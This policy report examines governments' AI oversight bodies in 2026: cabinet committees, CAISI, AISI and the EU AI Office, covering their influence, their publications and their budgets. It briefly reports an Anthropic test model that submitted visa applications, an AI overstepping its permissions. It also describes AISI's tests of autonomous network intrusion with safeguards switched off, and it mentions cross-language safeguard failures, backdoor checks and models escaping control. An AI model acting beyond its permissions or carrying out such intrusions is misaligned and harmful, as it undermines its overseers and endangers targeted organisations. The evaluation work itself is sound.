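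Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November and will chair it. It is meant to unlock the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement names no other members and gives no timetable, but the committee has more formal power than the American Force. Its decisions bind British ministers, and a prime minister who chairs it can immediately overrule a reluctant department. But prime ministers have very little time, and if Burnham loses interest or leaves office, the committee could stop meeting without anyone abolishing it.

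### Statutory bodies in Japan and South Korea

A law can protect a lead body from this. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, created an AI Strategic Headquarters inside the Cabinet. The prime minister leads it and every other minister is a member, so it is much like a cabinet committee set up by law. The headquarters drafts the national AI plan and can ask ministries, agencies and local governments for information and help. It doesn't police companies, and the act contains no penalties for them.

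Shigeru Ishiba's government passed the act and held the headquarters' first meeting in September 2025. Ishiba left office the next month, and Sanae Takaichi's cabinet adopted the first plan in December. The work therefore continued under a new prime minister, although both leaders came from the same party.

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol set up a National AI Committee by decree in 2024 and lost office in April 2025 after declaring martial law. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, won the election that followed and replaced the committee with a National AI Strategy Committee that September. By then the National Assembly had passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and provides for a presidential committee on AI. The president chairs the committee. It has to approve the national AI plan that the science ministry prepares, whereas the American Force only has to make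 recommendations.

Lee could reshape the committee because it rested on a decree, just as Trump could revoke Biden's order. A future president would need the legislature's agreement to abolish the statutory committee. But a law can't make a president take the committee seriously, and a committee that meets only to approve a ministry's draft wouldn't add much.

### Party and state in China

Several Communist Party and state bodies share responsibility for AI in China. The Party sets the direction through commissions of senior leaders, and state ministries carry it out. The two often overlap. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates chatbots and other generative AI services, is the same organisation as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In 2023 the Party also created a Central Science and Technology Commission, with the science ministry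 as its working office. When the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, it assigned coordination to the state planning agency.

The Party leaders who sit on the commissions should have no trouble instructing agencies, because ministers answer to them. But the system still spreads responsibility for AI over several organisations with different aims. The planning agency wants companies to adopt AI, while the internet regulator is most concerned with the content that models produce. Because the commissions publish little about their meetings, outsiders can rarely tell how the leadership settles conflicts between the two.

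### American officials and frontier models in 2026

The United States had no AI czar for most of 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, gave up the job in March, and Clayton took it over in October. In between, the administration had to decide how to handle the most capable models Anthropic and OpenAI had yet produced.

Formally, the Department of Commerce, which contains CAISI, was in charge and made the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, the decision actually came out of a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including Sacks (who no longer held his post), Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, seems to have had less influence than they did.

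The officials involved kept changing. Seven took part when the White House first responded to Mythos, according to Politico reporting cited by Transformer. They included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the White House staff secretary and a deputy chief of staff. None of the seven worked at CAISI, but its head at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Later, Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models, while a deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for terms closer to what Sacks wanted.

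Transformer reported that CAISI appears to have tested one of the models only days before the model went offline, but that CAISI's findings had little influence on what happened. This is good evidence that formal responsibility did not bring actual influence. A company that asked CAISI, the office that tests models, what the government required would have learned little.

Transformer's account is weaker evidence that a clear leader would have made better decisions. Presidents consult many people in a crisis, and a single official in charge might have imposed the same controls, or harsher ones. The account also relies partly on unnamed sources, and people who talk to reporters about a power struggle often favour one side. Politics may explain CAISI's weakness just as well as confusion over who is in charge. Clearer lines of authority would not have stopped the White House from removing the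 centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days in the job. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

The Force gives companies an obvious person to call. The disagreement remains, since Bessent and Michael are both members of the Force and Sacks is still advising.

### The argument for security agencies in charge

By choosing an intelligence chief to chair the Force, Trump took a side in an older argument. Clayton calls AI a national security issue, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and rejects the idea of a coordinated slowdown. The June 2026 order had already moved in this direction by letting the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as covered frontier models. The case for security leadership runs roughly as follows:

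1. The gravest risks of AI are threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
2. Security agencies have intelligence about these threats that civilian departments lack.
3. Some of the work has to be secret, and security agencies know how to keep secrets.
4. Threats can develop quickly, and security agencies can act fast.
5. So security agencies should lead.

An agency that starts from the gravest threats tends to look for the dangers it already knows. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, made this point about testing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expects security officials to worry about whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups about whether it leaks people's personal information. Intelligence officers writing a list of risks could easily leave out child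 safety. So far the Force's agenda has been broader than this concern would suggest. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which has nothing to do with a foreign enemy. But none of the three subjects in its risk study is obviously about jobs or unfair treatment.

Few people dispute that security agencies have better intelligence, but they can share it without being in charge of AI. SCSP, a think tank that wants more intelligence work on technology, proposes regular comparisons of American and foreign capabilities in its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community*, with an annual briefing for Congress and the public. In Britain, AISI gained security expertise while it was part of a civilian department. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's communications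 intelligence agency, according to Transformer.

Secrecy is sometimes necessary, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network, for example, would be useful to criminals. But secrecy also hides mistakes and favours to particular companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether a meeting is closed for a good reason. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees with members from outside government to have balanced membership and to open their meetings and records to the public. In November 2026 three watchdog groups sued the Pentagon for allegedly ignoring these rules when it set up a panel on the future of warfare, whose members include Elon Musk. Michael is a defendant, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Complaint* (2026).

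The Force also has outsiders, though the suit doesn't concern it. Riley reported that Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice would advise it from outside government, while Ruberry listed Sacks as a member. Whether Sacks is a member or an outside adviser could matter if someone asks a court to open the Force's records.

Speed is the least convincing premise. The Department of Commerce, a civilian department, restricted Anthropic's models quickly, and the more serious complaint is that technical evidence played so little part in that decision. Acting fast is dangerous when the people acting have misunderstood the model, and many of the people who understand frontier models work in companies, universities and civilian institutes. An intelligence agency has less contact with them, and researchers who want to publish or who lack a security clearance may not want to work with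 it.

Security agencies are also customers of AI companies. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). This creates a conflict of interest, because an agency under pressure to adopt a company's model has a reason to be lenient with that company. But the agency also has a reason to demand that the model be reliable.

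### The argument for civilians in charge

Supporters of civilian leadership point to the breadth of AI's effects. Most people will encounter AI at work, at school or in hospital, and the departments responsible for those places know what can go wrong there. Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* states that the use of AI "cannot be relegated to a single institutional silo". Opponents object that the risks differ in severity. They argue that a lead body has its priorities wrong if it gives a biased hiring tool as much attention as a model that can help make a pathogen, and that civilian officials without security clearances may not learn how close the second danger is.

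But they can deal with a security problem once they know about it. After a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, which Burnham suspected AI tools had enabled, the prime minister ordered an investigation. The prime minister also had the department set up an expert review and asked the country's most senior civil servant to commission a check of every department's defences.

Another premise is that civilian bodies work in public, so outsiders can correct them and have some reason to trust them. Nguyen regards legitimacy with the public and with allies as a condition of the Force's success. But civilian control doesn't guarantee openness. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce removed from its website, without explanation, a section on CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and British Cabinet committees meet in private. Even so, the public can usually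 see more of what a civilian department does, and secrecy there needs a special reason.

The last premise is that civilian agencies are closer to scientists and companies. CAISI is an example, since its staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. The objection is that this expertise achieves little without authority, and Transformer pointed out that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to CAISI. Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can also conflict with a finding that a profitable model is unsafe. For this reason, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy would be something of a compromise because it has both national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

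Nguyen suggests a way to give security agencies a say without giving them control. A national laboratory or federally funded research centre able to test frontier models would tell the companies' standards body what to measure for national security, and a technology policy group would do the same for harms to the public. Some version of this, led by a civilian body whose staff are cleared to see the intelligence, looks better than what the United States has now. Briefing a civilian on a secret threat is much easier than opening an intelligence agency to public scrutiny. The civilian body would need enough authority that the White House couldn't ignore its test results, as it seems to have done with CAISI's.

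## AI safety and security institutes

CAISI and AISI are the two oldest AI safety institutes, a kind of government body that first appeared in November 2023. These institutes evaluate AI models, mostly the most capable ones, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They also do research, much of it on how to test models properly, because nobody has settled the methods yet. They advise ministers and other agencies, and help write the guidelines and standards that companies use in their own testing.

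A regulator may run similar tests, but it can also give orders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares CAISI with America's car-safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. An AI institute can test and publish data, but it can't set standards that companies must meet. A standards body writes documents that describe good practice, usually by agreement among experts from industry, and seldom tests particular products. An intelligence agency collects secret information about foreign governments and criminals, and publishes very little of it.

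These categories overlap. CAISI is part of NIST, which mostly works on measurement and standards, and the National Security Agency now runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities. But an institute depends more than bodies in the other categories on people choosing to listen to it. Its tests achieve very little if it can't publish the results and officials ignore them.

### The European AI Office

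The European AI Office is the hardest of these bodies to classify. The European Commission created it in early 2024 inside one of its departments, but it does most of what a safety institute does. Its technical staff evaluate general-purpose models, and it organised the drafting of a code of practice for the companies that make them.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also gives the Commission, through this office, powers that AISI and CAISI lack. The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, has systemic risk. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can require access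 to the source code. The Commission can then order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

The AI Office is therefore best understood as a regulator with an institute inside it. The advantage is that a company can't simply refuse to let the office test its model. The disadvantage is that engineers may be less candid with it. They can tell AISI's testers where they think a model is weak without worrying that AISI will fine their employer, whereas the AI Office might. The office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so it's too early to tell how much this matters.

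### The history of AISI and CAISI

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 to study the most advanced models. Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".

AISI's work changed less than its new name might suggest. Kyle (2025), in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, said AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of the department. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and was told to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Kyle also kept AISI's work on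 the risk that a model becomes dangerous without anyone misusing it, which many people would consider a safety issue.

The American institute has had three names in three years. The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in NIST. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but didn't close the institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's new term for AI. It published nearly all its work since the Biden years as CAISI.

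NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current remit. The centre is meant to be the industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps develop voluntary standards. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

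CAISI's remit differs from AISI's in two ways. First, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This leaves room for work on models that escape human control, but gives staff less of a mandate for it than Kyle gave AISI. Second, CAISI must represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That is an awkward job for a testing body, because a foreign official who reads a reassuring CAISI report on an American model has to remember that the centre is also supposed to argue against regulating it.

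### Institutes in other countries

Most of the other institutes started in 2024 or 2025, and few resemble AISI. AISI and CAISI are the ones known for regularly testing the leading American models before release. Several others test models already on the market or leave testing to partner organisations.

| Country | Body | Where it sits | Work on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute (2024) | A government agency for information technology | Mainly guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
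| South Korea | AI Safety Institute (2024) | A state electronics research institute | Research and testing, including of Korean models |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute (2024) | Nanyang Technological University | Tests of released models, especially in Asian languages |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | The industry department | Mainly funds and organises research |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (2025) | A network of universities and other partners | Mainly research and tools suited to India |
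| France | INESIA (2025) | Existing public bodies, coordinated from the centre of government | Evaluation by the member bodies |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute (announced 2025) | The industry department | Set up to assess new models and advise regulators |
| China | AI Safety and Development Association (2025) | A network of universities and research laboratories | Testing by some members |

The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, which causes confusion.

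Testing models in languages other than English is useful because developers do most of their safety training in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Testers in Singapore or Japan can find these failures more easily than testers in London.

China's association presents Chinese safety research to foreigners. It has no single laboratory of its own, and members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory carry out evaluations and have tested both American and Chinese models. France chose a similar structure for a different reason. Its government wanted to use the expertise already in its cybersecurity agency, national testing laboratory and other bodies rather than create a new body.

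### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, AISI published an evaluation of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluation tested whether either model could break into a well-defended company network without human help.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work its way through. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones in April. That range simulates an attack on a small and weakly defended company, and the testers had planted a route into its network. Finding a planted route is easier than finding a weakness that nobody knows about, so AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route.

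Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Each model started with a network connection but no login details. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the testers told each model only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the computers in the research part of the company.

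AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what they could do. The models had no internet access. The network had automated security software but no security staff watching it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, at 42.6 hours and $429, but succeeded in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Headlines about a five-hour break-in refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

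The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed, even on this network. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The true rate is probably higher than that, but twelve runs are too few to establish that it is close to 100 percent.

AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

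The testers acknowledged several limitations. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so they effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real employees. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network offers an attacker fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

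AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all improve its performance. This is a reasonable claim about the models' abilities, but not about their minimum success rate against real companies, where security staff might notice the intruder and shut it out. The comparison between the models is more reliable than the absolute result, because all three faced the same range, presumably with the same error. Only the two newer models got through, though AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

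The evaluation was useful outside AISI. OpenAI had already placed both models in "Critical", the top category of its own scale for hacking ability, and AISI's results support that rating. An outside check is worth having because a company that grades its own models could make mistakes or have reasons to distort the grade. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the evaluation by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. However, the public had to wait for the results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI published its system card on 17 November, and AISI published its report two weeks later.

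### The removal of CAISI's director

An evaluation like this one is worth reading only if the testers were free to report what they found. CAISI has had more trouble with that freedom than AISI, starting with its leadership.

In April 2026 the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but Burns was out within four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* account that the White House removed Burns after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the official explanation, in which a Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said that the department had decided to go in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department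 picked Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The *Post*'s explanation accounts for why the Commerce Department changed its mind within days, which the department's own explanation does not. Burns's past is a reasonable concern, because the centre's director oversees tests of Anthropic's models and might go easy on former colleagues. But very few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them learned at a handful of companies. Governments usually handle such conflicts by recusing the official from decisions about a former employer. If the White House instead excludes people because it dislikes their former employer, the centre loses good candidates, and its remaining staff learn that findings favourable to that company could be risky.

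Fall led CAISI for about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which is plausible, given how little attention its results received in the spring.

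### The dispute over CAISI's publications

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported on 9 June that the White House was reining the centre in, and its headline linked the move to growing national security concerns.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the reports on 26 June. Budd pointed out that other researchers build on CAISI's published findings. CAISI had also shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and exposed serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Budd supported the National Security Agency's new role in testing and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. The letter asked only that the administration let CAISI continue its work and publish its research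 "to the extent possible".

The administration could reasonably argue for some restriction. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks might help criminals, and Trump's order of 2 June had just put the most sensitive testing under a classified process. But AISI faces the same problem and published its Zero Energy results. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI in November, so it hasn't explained why an edited report would be too dangerous.

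CAISI still publishes some assessments, contrary to accounts that it has stopped altogether. In July it issued the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI, which found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. NIST's page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that, according to reports, the latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. The action plan had told CAISI to study both topics and publish the results "as appropriate".

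The centre still publishes some evaluations, but the two known examples since June both concern foreign models, so Americans cannot now read their government's tests of the American models that most of them use. In late 2024, the American institute and AISI jointly published evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The shift towards China had begun before June, since the two CAISI evaluations that Budd cites are both of DeepSeek models. The June instruction may have changed CAISI's public output less than the headlines suggested.

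### AISI and Parliament

AISI has also had complaints, mostly about access. In July 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. AISI didn't confirm the request until September, and then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be unavailable. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

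This is much less serious than an order not to publish, and poor scheduling could explain it. Also in July, Burnham abolished the department that housed AISI, though the institute's website still described it as part of that department at the end of November. But no statute sets out AISI's obligations to Parliament, so MPs depend largely on ministers and on the institute's goodwill.

AISI isn't independent of the government either. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI has been at least as close to Downing Street as CAISI has been to the White House, so worries about CAISI's reporting line apply to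 AISI too. The difference so far is that AISI has kept publishing, including things that ministers might have preferred to play down.

### Why AISI seems to have more influence

Transformer argued in summer 2026 that AISI has more influence than CAISI. Its best evidence is that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI also regularly works with other British agencies, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how American agencies use CAISI's results.

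AISI's influence is harder to judge in a more recent example. On 29 November its two directors wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee, published it, and announced the Cabinet committee on AI. Few technical bodies get such attention from a head of government. But a prime minister could hardly have planned a Cabinet committee and an international campaign overnight, so the letter probably supported decisions Burnham had already made. AISI may have shaped those decisions earlier, in private, but it was not the only possible influence. Byrne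 (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that many of the prime minister's principles had appeared in an MPs' report two weeks before.

Legal status can't explain the gap, because neither institute can order a company to do anything.

Staff and money explain part of the gap between AISI and CAISI. AISI has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer, and estimates put its budget at six to eight times CAISI's. Finding vulnerabilities takes a lot of skilled labour, so a larger team should find more of them. CAISI's team is small, but Transformer reports that many consider its members among the best technical staff in Washington.

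Secrecy makes the gap look bigger than it is. CAISI may have given companies findings that never appeared in a system card, or given agencies unpublished advice. But secrecy also reduces real influence, because a hospital or bank can't act on a test result it hasn't seen.

Politics, rather than any of these factors, explains why the White House paid so little attention to CAISI's tests when it restricted Anthropic's models. In particular, senior officials were rivals, and Bessent and Cairncross clashed, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Officials who have already taken sides over a company have little use for a neutral test of its model. The timing also supports this explanation, because the American institute was already small and had no legal powers in 2024, when it was publishing joint evaluations with AISI. Since then, officials above it have greatly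 changed its leadership and its freedom to publish.

AISI has also had an easier job. The companies whose models it tests are mostly American, and British ministers have not had to decide in public whether to block one of those models on AISI's advice. Such a decision would now jeopardise the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to the government's new biosecurity laboratory. AISI's influence will be easier to judge once it has given a prime minister unwelcome findings about a company the government needs.

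### Proposals to put the institutes in law

Some American legislators want to protect CAISI by writing it into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June 2026, would establish the centre in law and give it slightly more money. It would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make CAISI a separate office within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organisations to audit AI models, and frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. Transformer gave the full draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats objected to its limits on state AI laws. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts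 of it separately. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

South Korea's AI Basic Act already provides for a safety institute under the science ministry. In Britain, Kyle proposed in November 2024 to make AISI an arm's-length body by law, but Parliament hasn't passed such a law.

A statute would stop a president from closing CAISI unilaterally, and it might help with recruitment, because people are more willing to join an office they expect to exist in three years. It would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026, because the White House could still have removed Burns and the administration could still have told the centre to stop publishing. To address those problems, a law would need to give the director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation by a set date. Congress could add both provisions to the AI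 Security and Innovation Act without giving CAISI any power over companies.

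## What governments spend on AI safety

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, which means setting the most that Congress intends to spend. The centre could spend only what Congress then provided in a separate law, called an appropriation. Figures for government spending on AI safety often mix up authorised and appropriated amounts.

### Kinds of money

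Money for an American agency usually starts as a request in the president's annual budget, which Congress can ignore. Congress also often appropriates less than it has authorised. The American budget year begins in October and is named after the year in which it ends, so budget year 2027 began in October 2026.

For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the official explanation of the law quoted by Federal Budget IQ. CAISI's $10 million was the same as in 2024 and 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, mistakenly credited the whole $55 million to CAISI and called it the centre's largest allocation ever.

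CAISI also has a loan of $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects. Agencies normally have to repay such loans from later budgets, so a loan doesn't permanently increase an agency's funding. Research grants count towards an institute's budget but pay for work done elsewhere, so an institute that gives most of its money away can have a large budget and hardly any testers.

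Companies sometimes contribute in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's biosecurity laboratory model credits worth up to twice what the government is putting in. But the credits can't be used to pay salaries, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value, since a company with spare computing capacity gives up little by letting someone else use it.

### CAISI and AISI compared

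CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP added the $10 million appropriation to half of the loan, which covers both 2025 and 2026.

AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year. The Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI has about $88 million a year, 5.9 times as much as CAISI, or nearly nine times as much if the loan is excluded.

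AISI's budget is 5.9 times CAISI's, but it has more than three times as many staff, so it spends at most about twice as much per person. That doesn't mean it pays people twice as much, because the budget also covers computing time and outside firms, such as the one that helped build the Zero Energy test network. CAISI can afford little of either. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 and leave nothing for anything else.

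The gap looks even wider relative to the size of the two governments. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on CAISI to match Britain's share. That seems too high, because total public spending in Britain is roughly a quarter of US federal spending, which would make the equivalent about $350 million. CAISI's budget is a small fraction of either figure.

These figures cover two offices, not all that their countries spend on AI safety. CAISI's budget excludes the National Security Agency's classified tests and the other $45 million of NIST's AI research, some of which helps people measure how reliable AI systems are.

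In October HM Treasury announced "an additional £120 million" for AISI, whose current annual budget is £66 million, but did not say how many years the money covers. It would raise the annual budget to £126 million if spread over two years, or £96 million if spread over four. The £240 million in the government's January progress report probably also covers several years, since it is more than three and a half times AISI's current annual budget. Adding either sum to the £66 million would give a misleading total.

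CAISI may now have less money than it did in the summer. Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget, and agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgaps generally hold agencies at the previous year's appropriation, which was $10 million for CAISI, and the loan was meant to last only until the end of September.

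Few of the other institutes publish directly comparable budgets. Canada's 2024 budget promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, which is less than CAISI's appropriation. Australia committed A$29.9 million to its institute in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Neither institute regularly tests the leading American models before release, so they can work with smaller teams and computing budgets.

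### Safety, promotion and private investment

Governments spend much more on promoting AI than on testing it, though Britain's October package is an exception. Ministers announced around £600 million in total, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the total of the individual items at £621 million, with two thirds going to the four security programmes.

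Some of the security money also supports industry. For example, the £60 million for a National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber-security companies. AISI's £120 million, which most directly pays for testing frontier models, is less than a fifth of the package.

The American figures are much more lopsided. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in publicly funded research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), more than 300 times CAISI's funding for the year. The pledge shows that the government can find money for AI when it wants to, although much of the $5 billion could go to useful science unrelated to frontier models, and some of it might even help researchers make AI more reliable.

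Private investment is much larger still. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. That is about $84 million an hour, close to AISI's annual budget.

Ratios like these are good evidence that governments will struggle to compete for staff and computing power. IFP's estimate assumes a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and the leading AI companies can pay far more.

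The ratios don't show how much oversight is enough. A model needs the same tests whether it runs in one data centre or fifty, so testing costs don't have to rise in line with construction. Car regulators also spend less than car factories. The companies do their own safety work too, most of which isn't counted in their capital spending. An estimate of what it would cost to test every frontier model properly would be more useful, and some of the American proposals attempt one.

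### The proposals for CAISI

The Trump administration's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their abilities, weaknesses and security threats. The other $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, with an emphasis on free speech and "American values". NIST would also get 34 new posts for AI work.

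In their presentation *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) give the request as $28 million, but they seem to have counted an adjustment of about $1 million twice.

The same budget would cut NIST's total funding from $1,847 million to $854 million. More than half of that drop comes from the end of one-off projects that members of Congress had added for 2026, and without those projects the cut is about 28 percent. NIST's biotechnology work would lose $19 million, slightly more than CAISI would gain, which is odd given the government's concern about biological weapons.

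The House of Representatives' proposal is smaller. In its report on the 2027 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) offers CAISI "up to $15,000,000". The maximum is 50 percent more than the 2026 appropriation, but the increase would only replace the loan. CAISI would also have to spend part of the money on a new grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location, so its testers could have less than they had in 2026.

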